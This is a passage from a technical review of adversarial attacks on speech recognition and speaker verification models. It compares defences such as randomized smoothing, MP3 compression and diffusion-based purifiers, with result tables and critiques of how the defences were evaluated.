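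If the random noise is much larger than the perturbation, the model can barely distinguish noisy copies of the clean recording from noisy copies of the attacked one. The model must then handle noise well, so Olivier and Raj either retrained it on noisy speech for one epoch or put a standard noise-reduction filter in front of it.

They tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it and runs 50 steps of PGD. The attack averages the gradient over 16 draws of the noise at each step, or 800 gradients per recording, and treats the filter as leaving the signal unchanged. At an SNR of 25 dB, the attack raised the WER of an undefended DeepSpeech 2 to 100%. To reach the same WER, it needed an SNR of 20 dB against MP3 compression and between 10 and 15 dB against smoothing. When the SNR was at least 20 dB, smoothing lowered the WER by 20 to 50 points.

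They also ran Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack, which looks for the quietest perturbation that works. In the next table, a lower SNR therefore means the defence made the attack harder, and σ is the standard deviation of the added noise.

| Defence on DeepSpeech 2 | WER on clean speech | SNR of the targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.01, retrained | 11% | 14 dB |
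| Smoothing, σ = 0.02, retrained | 14% | 8 dB |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.02, filter only | 31% | 5 dB |

More noise makes the recogniser harder to attack but less accurate on clean speech. Some of the apparent protection may come from the attack's noisy and approximate gradients.

Smoothing can also provide a guarantee. Suppose the WER of a noisy copy, measured against a given sentence, is below some limit with probability p > 1/2. After any perturbation with an L2 norm below R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, the WER is still below that limit more than half the time. With σ = 0.02 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.047. Spread equally over the 160,000 samples of a ten-second recording, this allows a change of only 0.00012 per sample, about four steps on the 16-bit scale. For speech with an RMS level of 0.05, the guarantee therefore covers only perturbations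 at least 53 dB quieter than the speech, far below the levels at which smoothing helped in the tests. Estimating p reliably also takes thousands of transcriptions per recording.

### When the attacker knows the defence

A 2026 study of speaker verification by Bai and colleagues shows how much a defence's score can depend on the attacker's knowledge. They tested purifiers, which process each recording before the verification system receives it. Their own purifier, PnP, is a small network trained on clean speech and iterative adversarial examples. It produces noise intended to bring an attacked recording closer to the right speaker. PnP-Gaussian adds this noise directly, while PnP-Diff mixes it with the recording in one or more steps, using proportions taken from a diffusion model.

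The table gives equal error rates for ECAPA-TDNN under 50 steps of MI-FGSM. The third column uses perturbations computed without the purifier. For the last column, the attacker computes gradients through the purifier and the verification system together.

| Defence | No attack | Attack ignores the defence | Attack includes the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – |
| Random noise, σ = 0.01 | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
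| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| PnP-Gaussian | 4.30% | 6.70% | 53.30% |
| PnP-Diff, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

Plain random noise works as well as any other defence in the table when the attack ignores the defence. When the attack accounts for the defence, the error rate with random noise rises to 41.6%. The rate is above 50% for PnP-Gaussian but stays below 10% for the two-step version of PnP-Diff.

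The result for AudioPure raises doubts about the lower figures. AudioPure adds noise and then removes some of it with a diffusion model, but Bai and colleagues found that the added noise provides nearly all the protection. At the setting they used, AudioPure's output scores almost the same as speech with plain random noise on every quality measure they report. Two defences with such similar effects on the sound should be about equally robust, yet their error rates under the informed attack differ by 31 points. The attack may be getting poor gradients through the diffusion model. Testing AudioPure on the perturbations computed against plain noise would show whether it is really more robust.

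The informed attack could also be stronger. PnP's output is partly random, but Bai and colleagues don't mention averaging the gradient over several noise draws, which Olivier and Raj did. They also stopped at 50 steps, which was too few even without a purifier.
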